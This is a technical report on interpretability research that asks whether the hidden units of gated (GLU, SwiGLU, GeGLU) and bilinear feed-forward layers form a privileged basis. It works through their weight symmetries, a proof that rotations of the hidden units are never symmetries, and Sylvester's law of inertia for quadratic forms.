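# Whether the hidden units of gated linear units and bilinear layers form a privileged basis

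## What are gated and bilinear layers, and what would make their hidden basis privileged?

A gated linear unit in a neural network multiplies two linear functions of the same input, usually after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Most current open language models contain layers with thousands of these units. Researchers who want to know what such a model computes often study the units one at a time, looking for the texts on which a unit's value is large and the effect the unit then has on the model's predictions. This makes sense only if single units are a natural way to divide up the layer. For an older kind of layer, built on a function called ReLU, there is a fairly simple mathematical reason to think they are. It is less clear that this reason applies to gated layers, and least clear for bilinear layers, which are gated layers without the nonlinear function.

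### The feed-forward layer

A transformer, the network behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. Feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLP layers, transform each vector separately and contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the token's original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

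In a plain feed-forward layer, a matrix first maps the input x, a vector from the residual stream, to a longer vector, typically four times as long. An activation function then changes each entry separately, and a second matrix, the output projection, maps the result back to the width of the stream. The entries that go into the output projection are the layer's hidden units, or neurons.

The activation function is usually one of these:

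- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- Swish(z) = z·s(z), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic sigmoid

Swish is also called SiLU. All three functions are close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, while GELU and Swish are smooth and dip slightly below zero when z is negative. At z = −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU gives −0.16 and Swish gives −0.27.

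### Gated and bilinear layers

A hidden unit in a gated layer has two weight vectors on its input side. The gate weights g produce the number g·x, which goes through an activation function σ. The value weights v produce v·x, which stays as it is. The unit's activation is the product of the two:

h = σ(g·x)(v·x)

The unit then adds hp to the residual stream, where p is a third vector, the unit's output weights. The layer's output is the sum over all units i, y = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x)pᵢ. The layer is the original GLU if σ is the logistic sigmoid, ReGLU if σ is ReLU, GeGLU if σ is GELU, and SwiGLU if σ is Swish. A bilinear layer has no σ, so its units compute (g·x)(v·x). These formulas omit bias terms (constants added to g·x and v·x), as most of the literature does.

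To see how the variants differ, let x = (1, 2), g = (0, 1) and v = (1, 1), so that g·x = 2 and v·x = 3. The last column of the table gives the same unit's activation when the input is −x.

| Unit | Formula | At x | At −x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gating | max(0, g·x) | 2 | 0 |
| GLU | s(g·x)(v·x) | 2.64 | −0.36 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g·x)(v·x) | 6 | 0 |
| GeGLU | GELU(g·x)(v·x) | 5.86 | 0.14 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(g·x)(v·x) | 5.28 | 0.72 |
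| Bilinear | (g·x)(v·x) | 6 | 6 |

The bilinear unit has the same value at x and at −x, because the two changes of sign cancel. A ReGLU unit that is active at x is zero at −x, and units with the two smooth gates are close to zero there. Doubling x doubles the ReLU unit's value but multiplies the values of the ReGLU and bilinear units by four.

*Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the GLU for a kind of language model that predates the transformer. The GLU was meant to make training easier. Older gates squashed both factors of the product, which shrank the gradients as layers were added, whereas the GLU leaves the value reading linear and so gives gradients a linear path through the layer. The paper also points out that a ReLU is already a sort of gate, since it multiplies its input by one or zero depending on the sign. A ReLU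 unit is therefore a gated unit with a hard on-off gate and the same vector for g and v, which gated layers allow to differ.

The same paper also tested the bilinear variant, which it credits to Mnih and Hinton (2007). On a benchmark of a billion words, a purely linear network reached a perplexity of 115 (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The bilinear network reached 61, and the GLU was about 20 points lower still. Multiplication alone therefore provided a lot of useful nonlinearity, though the sigmoid still helped.

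Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced these layers to the transformer. A gated layer has three matrices where the plain one has two, so he cut the number of hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and the amount of computation equal. He then trained each variant to fill in missing stretches of text. The three plain layers ended with log-perplexities between 1.677 (ReLU) and 1.683 (Swish). Bilinear reached 1.648, ReGLU 1.645, SwiGLU 1.636 and GeGLU 1.633. Each result comes from one full training run, and repeated shorter runs varied by 0.003 to 0.010, so the difference between bilinear and ReGLU is too small to be meaningful. The product still accounts for about two thirds of GeGLU's gain over ReLU, and the activation function inside the gate accounts for the rest.

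Shazeer offered no explanation for this and credited "divine benevolence". Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. In a simplified theory of very wide two-layer networks, they find that gating makes the training problem better conditioned, so the loss falls faster. In their experiments, gating leaves the gap between training and test loss about the same.

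Lyu and colleagues describe gated layers, especially SwiGLU, as the default feed-forward block in modern language models. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families that adopted SwiGLU. Shi and Fu work with Qwen3 models that use SwiGLU and with a Gemma model that has a GELU gate in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026).

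Interest in bilinear layers comes mainly from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network computes. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued for them because they are much simpler mathematically, but noted that he knew of no performance tests on models larger than Shazeer's, which were modest in size. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, later found that bilinear layers matched the loss of SwiGLU layers when trained for the same time and did slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data.

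Anyone who goes from here to the papers should watch the letters. The same three sets of weights appear under many names, and some of the names collide:

| Source | Gate weights g | Value weights v | Output weights p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauphin and colleagues | V | W | none |
| Shazeer | W | V | W₂ |
| Pearce and colleagues | V | W | P |
| Lyu and colleagues | W | P | V |
| Shi and Fu | W_g | W_u | W_o |

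V can thus be the gate, value or output matrix. The u in W_u stands for "up", from another common convention. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) follows that convention and calls the gate, value and output matrices Gate-Proj, Up-Proj and Down-Proj. The rest of this report uses g, v and p. In a bilinear layer the labels "gate" and "value" are arbitrary, since swapping g and v changes nothing.

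### What a privileged basis is

The hidden units form a vector, with one axis for each entry. Sometimes those axes carry no meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses word embeddings as an example. If we multiply every embedding by a random invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that use the embeddings by the inverse of M, the two changes cancel. The model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate of every embedding now holds something different. We therefore have no reason to expect any particular coordinate to be meaningful, so the basis is not privileged.

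By their definition, a basis is privileged when something about the architecture makes its directions special. Their standard example is an activation function that acts on each entry separately. It "breaks the symmetry" between the axes and all other directions, which may encourage features to line up with the axes. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, normally by a direction in activation space.

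A two-dimensional example shows how a ReLU breaks the symmetry. Suppose the vector just before the ReLU is z = (−2, 1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 1). Rotating z by 45 degrees before the ReLU, the trick that worked for the embeddings, gives (−2.12, −0.71). Both entries are negative, so the ReLU returns (0, 0), and the output projection can't undo the rotation because no matrix can turn (0, 0) into (0, 1). Without the ReLU, rotating back would restore z exactly. Some changes are still harmless, such as reordering the entries or doubling one of them and halving the matching output weights, but these keep the same set of axes.

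A privileged basis gives features a reason to align with single units, but Elhage and colleagues stress that features often fail to do so. Their main explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If a layer with 2,000 units represents 10,000 features, most features cannot have a unit to themselves, even in a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a unit has a meaning, but it isn't enough to show that the unit has one.

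### Three tests

The question of whether a layer has a privileged basis is therefore several questions, and separating them resolves much of the disagreement over gated layers.

One test, which we call the formula test, uses the layer's formula to determine which changes of basis a person can apply to the hidden vector and then cancel by adjusting other weights. Any invertible matrix works for word embeddings, but only reordering and positive rescaling work for a ReLU layer.

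Another is about the function that the layer computes. The units are identifiable if someone could work them out, up to their order and trivial rescalings, by feeding the layer any inputs they like and observing only its outputs. This test is stricter than the formula test, because a different set of weights might compute the same function without being a rotated or rescaled copy of the original set. The question is also practical, since Shi and Fu use chosen inputs and observed outputs to estimate the secret weights of gated layers.

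The alignment test checks empirically whether the features in a trained network line up with its units. The evidence is mixed even for ordinary layers. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) cites some studies in which neurons represent single ideas and others that found no alignment, and describes an emerging consensus that there is at least some tendency towards alignment. Elhage and colleagues expected the activation function in language models to push features to align with the neurons of the feed-forward layers, but they found those neurons much harder to interpret than they had hoped.

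A layer can therefore pass the formula test but fail the alignment test, for example because of superposition. The reverse also occurs. A transformer's formula leaves the residual stream free to rotate (apart from a small dependence in the normalization step), so its coordinates should have no special role. But other researchers had noticed that a few coordinates take very large values, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this in a 200-million-parameter model in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*.

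They measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured values were far higher. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, which confirmed that the formula doesn't favor any basis. They then trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis in the stream dropped to almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails remained, but in the coordinates the layers computed in. They did not claim to have proved the cause, but they suspect Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so it treats the stored coordinates differently from other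 directions.

In 2022, "privileged basis" meant a basis that the architecture singles out, and by 2023 the term also covered a basis that stands out in the activations, whatever the cause. Both uses are reasonable, but evidence that a basis is privileged in one sense does not establish that it is privileged in the other. For example, extreme values on single coordinates of a SwiGLU layer would not prove that the layer's formula singles out those coordinates.

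### The puzzle of the bilinear layer

The three tests matter most for bilinear layers, where two plausible lines of thought lead in opposite directions.

The unit in the numerical example above, (g·x)(v·x) with g = (0, 1) and v = (1, 1), multiplies out to x₁x₂ + x₂². Every bilinear unit expands in this way into a quadratic form, which is a weighted sum of products of pairs of input coordinates. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of units, so it is a quadratic form too. Pearce and colleagues collect the coefficients for one output in a symmetric matrix Q, the interaction matrix, so that the output equals xᵀQx. Q does not identify the hidden units, because different sets of units can have the same weighted sum. For instance, x₁² + x₂² equals the sum of the squared coordinates of x along any pair of perpendicular axes. In this description, the units look about as arbitrary as the coordinates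 of a word embedding. Sharkey leans towards this view when he discusses which directions to read in the two linear maps of a bilinear layer. He calls the choice somewhat arbitrary because linear transformations imply no particular privileged basis.

But the layer multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and this operation, like a ReLU, does not commute with rotation. Suppose two hidden units have gate readings (1, 1) and value readings (1, −1). Their products are (1, −1). Rotating both pairs of readings by 45 degrees gives (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), whose products are (0, 0). As with the ReLU, no output projection can recover the original products. By this calculation, the layer depends on the choice of axes even without an activation function.

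Both calculations are correct. The rotation shows that the entries of a given list of products can't be mixed freely, but the sum of squares shows that an entirely different list can sometimes have the same total. A bilinear layer could therefore be rigid under the formula test even though its function doesn't determine its hidden units.

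## Which changes to the weights leave the layer's output unchanged?

The formula test has an exact answer because a hidden unit affects the rest of the model only through its contribution hp to the residual stream. Any change to g, v and p that keeps hp the same for every x is a weight symmetry. Any reordering of the units is also a weight symmetry, because the layer adds up their contributions. Only symmetries that hold for all values of the weights matter for the formula test.

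### Symmetries of a single unit

A bilinear unit contributes (g·x)(v·x)p. This contribution stays the same if we multiply g by α and v by β and divide p by αβ, for any nonzero α and β. The factors can be negative, so any two of the three vectors can change sign together. Swapping g and v also leaves the contribution unchanged.

A ReGLU, SwiGLU or GeGLU unit is a bilinear unit times an extra factor m that depends only on the gate reading:

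h = m(g·x)·(g·x)(v·x)

For SwiGLU, m(z) is the sigmoid s(z), and for GeGLU it is Φ(z). For ReGLU it is a step, equal to 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A change that preserves the output of a bilinear unit preserves the output of a gated unit only if it also leaves m unchanged. Swapping g and v makes m depend on the value reading instead of the gate reading, so the swap changes the output of all three gated units. Multiplying g by α turns m(z) into m(αz). A step stays the same under any positive α and reverses under a negative one, so ReGLU allows g to be rescaled only by a positive α. The functions s and Φ rise smoothly from 0 to 1, and changing α makes the rise steeper, shallower or reversed. Rescaling p can't compensate, because m(αz) is one half at z = 0 for every α, so the only constant factor that could relate the two curves is 1. SwiGLU and GeGLU therefore require α = 1. The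 value weights don't enter m, so β remains free in every gated unit.

All the layers in this table also allow reordering. The last column counts the numbers that can vary continuously for each unit.

| Unit | Allowed rescaling | Swap of g and v | Continuous parameters per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | (αg, p/α), α > 0 | no v | 1 |
| Plain GELU or Swish | none | no v | 0 |
| Bilinear | (αg, βv, p/(αβ)), α ≠ 0, β ≠ 0 | yes | 2 |
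| ReGLU | (αg, βv, p/(αβ)), α > 0, β ≠ 0 | no | 2 |
| GLU, SwiGLU, GeGLU | (g, βv, p/β), β ≠ 0 | no | 1 |

To check the SwiGLU entry, take the earlier example with x = (1, 2), g = (0, 1) and v = (1, 1). The activation is 5.28 at x and 0.72 at −x. With β = −2, the value weights become (−2, −2), and the activations become −10.57 and −1.43. The output weights become −p/2, so the contributions are still 5.28p and 0.72p. Now double g instead and halve p. The contributions become 5.89p and 0.11p, so one is too large and the other too small, and no rescaling of p can correct both. (If the layer has biases, the bias added to g·x or v·x has to scale along with g or v.)

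Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves the reordering, sign and scale symmetries of v and p for gated layers. He also explains that plain layers have no sign flip because flipping the sign of g would require an activation function with σ(−z) = −σ(z), which ReLU, GELU and Swish don't satisfy. In a gated unit, the flip applies to the value reading, which doesn't pass through an activation function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) likewise finds that a plain GELU layer allows only reordering, while a ReLU layer has a broader family of symmetries because ReLU is piecewise linear.

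The changes that leave the output the same have as many continuous parameters in SwiGLU as in a plain ReLU layer, and one more per unit in a bilinear layer. The extra parameter isn't evidence of a less privileged basis, because every change in the table acts on one unit at a time or reorders whole units, without mixing them.

### Why a rotation is never on the list

The 45-degree example in the previous section showed only that one particular rotation fails when applied to both the gate and value readings. A short proof also rules out a more flexible scheme that uses one matrix for the gate readings, a different one for the value readings and a third to correct the result.

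Collect the gate readings of n units in a vector a and their value readings in a vector b. The bilinear hidden vector is then a⊙b, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose that three n-by-n matrices satisfy

C((Aa)⊙(Bb)) = a⊙b

for every a and every b, chosen independently. In the layer, A would change the gate weights, B the value weights, and C the output projection.

1. A must be invertible. If Aa = 0 for some a, then the left side is zero for every b, so a⊙b is zero even when every entry of b is 1, and that means a = 0. The same argument applies to B. C is invertible as well, because a⊙b can be any vector at all.
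2. Let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. For two different positions i and j, eᵢ⊙eⱼ = 0. Since C is invertible, (Aeᵢ)⊙(Beⱼ) must be zero too. So column i of A and column j of B never have nonzero entries in the same row.
3. Take any row k. A is invertible, so the row has a nonzero entry in A, say in column i. By step 2, row k of B is then zero everywhere except in column i, where it can't be zero because B is invertible. Running the argument the other way shows that row k of A is zero outside column i as well.
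4. Each row of A therefore has a single nonzero entry, and B has its nonzero entries in the same places. Different rows must use different columns, or A would not be invertible. So A and B put the units in the same new order and multiply each reading by a number.
5. Setting a = b = eᵢ shows that C restores the old order and divides each product by its two numbers.

These are exactly the reorderings and rescalings in the bilinear row of the table. A 45-degree rotation has rows with two nonzero entries, so it fails for every choice of B and C.

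Adding an activation function does not allow any more changes to the weights. The condition becomes C(σ(Aa)⊙(Bb)) = σ(a)⊙b. Setting b = eⱼ makes the right side depend only on aⱼ, the jth entry of a. Any new unit whose value reading includes bⱼ must then have a gate reading that depends only on aⱼ, which again rules out mixing units. The factor m determines which rescalings remain.

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) makes a similar observation about SwiGLU and names both the activation function and the elementwise product as obstacles to rotation. Removing the activation function still leaves the elementwise product, which the proof shows is enough to prevent rotation by itself.

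Algebraists have a theorem that covers the same ground. Multiply each aᵢbᵢ by a third number cᵢ and add up the results. Which invertible changes to the three lists leave the sum of aᵢbᵢcᵢ unchanged? Holtrup and Zuiddam (2026), in *Concise tensors with maximal symmetries*, give the answer and cite earlier work for it. Each list can be rescaled entry by entry, provided that the three factors at each position multiply to 1, and all three can be reordered together. That leaves 2n continuous parameters, or two for each unit, as in the table. (The theorem gives each list its own matrix, so the swap of g and v has to be added separately.)

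Their paper also lets us compare elementwise multiplication with other ways of multiplying two n-vectors to get a third. If the operation makes full use of all n dimensions of each vector, its symmetries can have up to n² + 1 continuous parameters. For 2,048 units that maximum is about 4.2 million, but elementwise multiplication has only 4,096. A typical operation has just two when n is at least 4, so elementwise multiplication isn't the most rigid operation possible, but its extra symmetries only stretch the axes.

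Attention layers have the kind of freedom that the hidden units lack. An attention head reads values with one matrix and writes its result with another, and no elementwise operation comes between them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that any invertible matrix can multiply the value matrix if its inverse multiplies the output matrix. For a head with 128 value dimensions that is 16,384 continuous parameters, and individual dimensions have no special role. For 128 SwiGLU units, they list only reordering and the rescaling of value and output weights, which has 128 parameters. (Some compression methods do rotate the hidden vector, but they perform the rotation as an extra step at run time instead of absorbing it into the existing weights.)

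### What the proof leaves open

The proof lets a and b vary independently, but in a real layer both are readings of the same x, which normally has fewer entries than there are hidden units. Suppose x has 768 entries and the layer has 2,048 units. Step 2 requires an input for which only unit i has a nonzero gate reading and only unit j has a nonzero value reading. That is 4,096 conditions on 768 numbers, and for most weights no such x exists. The equation is also stricter than necessary, because it requires C to restore all 2,048 products, while the layer outputs only 768 weighted sums of them.

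The proof covers changes that work for all weights, but particular weights may allow more. The sum of squares in the previous section was an extreme case, where every unit had g = v and the same p. *Fundamental invariants of orbit closures* (2015) contrasts this with sums of cubes or higher powers, where the only changes that preserve the sum are reorderings and multiplication by roots of unity (for real numbers, 1 and sometimes −1). The sum of squares therefore allows more changes because each unit has only two factors, the two are equal, and all units share the same output vector. A layer with many different output vectors has less of this freedom, though how much less depends on the weights.

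For some older networks, the symmetries of the formula are known to be the only changes to the weights that preserve the network's function. Sweeney cites a 1992 result by Sussmann for tanh networks with one hidden layer. If such a network has no redundant units, its function determines the units up to their order and sign. The proof above is not enough to establish an equally general result for gated layers.

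### What a reader of neurons can't take literally

If two sets of weights give the same output for every input, any property that differs between them reflects only how the model is stored. The symmetries therefore rule out some common interpretations of a hidden unit.

A unit's position in the list is one such accident. Sweeney notes that methods that identify hidden units by number, such as those that list "knowledge neurons", need a convention for the order (and in gated layers also for the sign) before anyone can compare their results across models. This is mainly a problem when the models come from separate training runs. When he compared models descended from the same base model, 96.2% to 100% of the residual stream's coordinates had kept their places. Those figures don't cover hidden units, but fine-tuning also starts from the base model's stored weights for those units, so their order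 probably changes little.

The sign of a SwiGLU or GeGLU unit's activation can only be interpreted together with the unit's output weights. An activation of −10 on a unit with output weights p has the same effect as +10 on a unit with output weights −p. A difference in a unit's sign between two texts is still meaningful, because flipping the unit's sign reverses its activation on both texts.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, account for this symmetry when they classify units by the cosines between the three weight vectors. A cosine near 1 means that two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a cosine near −1 means that they point in nearly opposite directions. Flipping v and p together reverses the sign of the cosine between g and p, so they use only its absolute value. The flip doesn't change the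 cosine between v and p, and they keep its sign, which shows whether a unit adds more of the direction that v reads or removes it.

That distinction would disappear in a bilinear layer, where g and p can both change sign while v stays the same. This turns a unit with v and p aligned into one with v and p opposed. For example, a unit that writes −u in proportion to (u·x)² removes u when u is present and adds more of −u when −u is present. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends on the signs chosen for g and p.

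The length of v has no meaning by itself either. Multiplying v by 100 and dividing p by 100 makes every activation of the unit 100 times larger but leaves the layer's output unchanged. A unit with large activations may therefore have little effect, and ranking units by activation size compares numbers on different scales. This rescaling doesn't affect the size of hp or the ratio between one unit's activations on two inputs. In SwiGLU and GeGLU, the length of g sets how sharply the gate switches, so the layer's function depends on it. In ReGLU and bilinear layers, a change in the length of g can be offset by changing the length of v or p, so only the product of the three lengths matters.

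When Shi and Fu reconstruct SwiGLU weights, their queries separate the length and sign of g from the rest, but they recover v and p only as a combined matrix pvᵀ, which doesn't determine the scale of either. Because computers store weights with limited precision, they choose the scale at which rounding to the target's number format changes the recovered weights least. But none of their four tests on targets that computed in ordinary limited precision reproduced every stored weight.

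A calculation by Pearce and colleagues shows why the labels "gate" and "value" are arbitrary in a bilinear layer. A unit with weight vectors g and v computes (g·x)(v·x) = xᵀgvᵀx. The antisymmetric part of gvᵀ contributes zero because the same x multiplies it on both sides. Only the symmetric part, ½(gvᵀ + vgᵀ), affects the unit, and swapping g and v leaves it unchanged. For example, the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 1), in either order, give the symmetric matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 1). Since the two vectors can be swapped in each unit separately, a layer with n units has 2ⁿ ways to divide its weights into a "gate matrix" and a "value matrix". A statistic that compares the two whole matrices, for example by their norms, therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice.

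### Where the symmetries matter in practice

These symmetries matter when researchers merge models by averaging the weights of separately trained networks. Averaging the 500th unit of one model with the 500th unit of another is useless if the two compute different things. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) therefore looks for the best one-to-one matching between the SwiGLU units of two models, and applies the same reordering to the gate, value and output weights. Reordering can't correct a difference in sign or scale, so averaging two units that compute the same thing may still give a poor result. In the worst case, the units have the same weights except that v and p are both flipped in one model. The averages of v and p are then zero, and the merged unit contributes nothing to the layer's output.

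Many models also allow sign flips in the residual stream, and Sweeney measured what happens there when a matching method doesn't account for them. He relabeled the coordinates of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, flipped a random half of the signs, and then tried to recover the labels from activations. Matching coordinates by their signed correlation found only about half of the right partners, because a flipped coordinate is perfectly anticorrelated with its partner. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation found all of them. The absolute value is also the right choice for SwiGLU units, because their signs can be flipped too.

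It is less clear how much the scale symmetry helps in merging. Li and Shen include it in their list and get good results overall. They measure the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises above the two original models' average loss along the straight line between their weights. Aligning two 160-million-parameter Pythia models cut the barrier from 6.28 to 0.18. But the ablations they report for this model remove transformations of the attention layers and the residual stream, so they don't measure what rescaling gated units contributes.

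Equivalent weights also behave differently in training. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that in SwiGLU, multiplying a unit's value weights by c and dividing its output weights by c divides the gradient for the value weights by c and multiplies the gradient for the output weights by c. With c = 10, a step of plain gradient descent changes the value weights by one hundredth as much relative to their length. A value weight's gradient is therefore an unreliable measure of its importance, although the product of the weight and its gradient is unaffected by the rescaling.

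*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested whether this matters over a full training run. In a 48-layer SwiGLU model with 63 million parameters, rescaling the value and output weights led to a gap of almost 35 points of perplexity between ordinary training and an alternative procedure called SAGGS+P. This was a single run of a small, unusually deep model, so the size of the gap may differ in other models. In *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, Shirodkar (2026) designed an optimizer whose steps respect the rescaling symmetries of ReLU and SwiGLU layers and several other symmetries. On a language model deliberately trained for too long, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with this optimizer and 5.88 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Because the optimizer handles several symmetries together, we can't tell from this result how much the SwiGLU rescaling matters.

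*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* draws a different lesson from the absence of rotations, recommending that optimizers treat the hidden units of a SwiGLU layer like the words in a vocabulary, which can be reordered but not blended. An update rule for the gate and value weights may then treat each unit's row separately, but it should give equivalent results in every rotated basis of the residual stream.

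## How many sets of hidden units can compute the same quadratic form?

Infinitely many sets of hidden units can usually compute the same single output of a bilinear layer. This doesn't conflict with the proof in the previous section, because that proof required the output projection to restore every product separately, and a single output is only a weighted sum of the products.

### From hidden units to an interaction matrix

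Choose one output coordinate, and let pᵣ be the weight with which unit r contributes to it. (In this section pᵣ is a single number, not a whole vector of output weights.) The output is

y = Σᵣ pᵣ(gᵣ·x)(vᵣ·x)

As the previous section showed, only the symmetric part of a unit's matrix gvᵀ affects the unit's value. Adding up these symmetric parts over all units, each multiplied by pᵣ, gives the interaction matrix:

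Q = Σᵣ pᵣ·½(gᵣvᵣᵀ + vᵣgᵣᵀ), so that y = xᵀQx

A layer with biases fits the same formula if we append a constant 1 to x.

The layer's outputs also determine Q. When the input has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, the output is the diagonal entry Qᵢᵢ. When the input has ones in positions i and j and zeros elsewhere, the output is Qᵢᵢ + Qⱼⱼ + 2Qᵢⱼ, so we can solve for Qᵢⱼ. Two sets of hidden units therefore compute the same output for every x exactly when they have the same Q.

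Q constrains the units only weakly, as a parameter count shows. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) trained a small language model whose bilinear layer has 1,024 inputs and 3,072 hidden units. For one output, Q has 524,800 independent entries, while the units have about 6.3 million weights (two vectors of 1,024 numbers and one output weight each). The weights can therefore change in at least 5.7 million independent directions without changing Q, and rescaling single units accounts for only 6,144 of these.

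### Two small examples

Each row of this table is a set of hidden units, and the last column gives their contributions at x = (3, 1).

| Output | Hidden units | Contributions at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² − x₂² | x₁² and −x₂² | 9 and −1 |
| x₁² − x₂² | (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂) | 8 |
| x₁² − x₂² | (1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² and −(0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)² | 20.25 and −12.25 |
| x₁² + x₂² | x₁² and x₂² | 9 and 1 |
| x₁² + x₂² | (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)² and (−0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂)² | 6.76 and 3.24 |
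| x₁² + x₂² | x₁(x₁ + 2x₂) and x₂(x₂ − 2x₁) | 15 and −5 |

The function x₁² − x₂² doesn't determine the number of units. Two units can compute it as a difference of squares, or one unit can compute it with g = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1). *Real Rank Geometry of Ternary Forms* (Michałek, Moon and colleagues, 2016) works out the continuous family that contains the third row, in which any two numbers whose squares differ by 1 can replace 1.25 and 0.75. The two directions in that row are only 28 degrees apart. As the two numbers grow, the directions move closer together and the two contributions grow without limit, while their sum stays at 8. A large contribution from a unit may therefore reflect only how this particular set of units splits up the function.

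The fifth row is the earlier example, x₁² + x₂², written along a different pair of perpendicular axes. A single unit can't compute this function, because its gate reading, and therefore its output, would be zero along some line through the origin, while x₁² + x₂² is zero only at the origin. The last row shows that the two units don't have to compute squares, and that their contributions can differ in sign.

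That row also illustrates a general way to change two units' weights without changing the sum of their contributions. We can absorb each unit's output weight into its value weights, so that both output weights are 1, then add tg₂ to v₁ and subtract tg₁ from v₂, for any number t. The first unit's contribution rises by t(g₁·x)(g₂·x) and the second unit's falls by the same amount. Starting from x₁² and x₂², setting t = 2 gives the last row. The method isn't limited to sums of squares, and works for any pair of units that contribute to the output, whatever their weights.

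### The general rule

Every product is a difference of two squares, since ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Any set of hidden units is therefore equivalent to a list of squares with positive and negative coefficients. James Joseph Sylvester proved in 1852 that the signs in such a list obey a strict rule. *Signatures in algebra, topology and dynamics* (2015) quotes his statement, which says that a change of variables can reduce a quadratic form to squares "in an infinite variety of ways", but that the number of positive squares and the number of negative squares never change. These numbers are the counts of positive and negative eigenvalues of Q, which we can call n₊ and n₋. (The rule applies to lists whose directions are linearly independent. A longer list can contain extra squares that cancel.)

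Michałek and colleagues describe all the shortest lists for a form that depends on all n of its variables. Apart from the order of the squares and the signs of the directions, any two shortest lists are related by a linear change of variables that leaves the form unchanged. If all the eigenvalues are positive, we can choose coordinates in which the form is a sum of squares, and these changes of variables are rotations. If the eigenvalues have mixed signs, the changes also include stretches like the one in the table's third row. In both cases there are n(n − 1)/2 continuous parameters, which is 523,776 for 1,024 variables. *On the degree of varieties of sum of squares* (Ferguson, Ottaviani and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for sums of squares over the complex numbers.

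Computing Q can take fewer hidden units than squares, because one unit can supply both a positive and a negative square. The minimum number of units is the larger of n₊ and n₋. This many are enough because we can pair positive squares with negative ones until one kind runs out. Each pair is a single product, λa² − μb² = (√λ·a − √μ·b)(√λ·a + √μ·b), so it takes one unit, as does each leftover square.

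At least n₊ units are needed. If there were fewer, making every gate reading zero would impose fewer than n₊ linear conditions. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span an n₊-dimensional space, so some nonzero x in that space would satisfy all the conditions. The units would output zero for this x, but xᵀQx is positive, a contradiction. The same argument, applied to the negative eigenvalues, shows that at least n₋ units are needed.

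A matrix Q with 600 positive and 424 negative eigenvalues needs 600 hidden units, and no Q on 1,024 inputs needs more than 1,024. The layer with 3,072 units therefore has at least three times as many as any single output needs.

The Schmidt rank of a quadratic form is the smallest number of products of linear forms that sum to it. Lampert and Ziegler (2022), in *On rank in algebraic closure*, study how this rank depends on which numbers are allowed as coefficients. With complex weights, x₁² + x₂² is the single product (x₁ + ix₂)(x₁ − ix₂), so a sum of 1,024 squares needs only 512 hidden units. Networks normally have real weights, and with those the same sum needs 1,024 units.

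When a set has as few units as possible, a single output determines the space that their weight vectors span. *A generalized Sylvester-Gallai type theorem for quadratic polynomials* (2020) proves this for complex coefficients, and it is also true for real weights. That space is the part of the input the units use, but the output usually doesn't determine how it is divided among the units. The exception is a Q that needs only one unit. A product of two linear functions has only one factorization, up to order and scale, so no other single unit computes the same Q.

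### The eigendecomposition is one choice among many

Faced with so many equivalent lists, an analyst can add a condition that picks one out. The usual condition is that the directions must be perpendicular to each other. Every real symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors w₁, w₂, … of length 1, with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, and

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ·x)²

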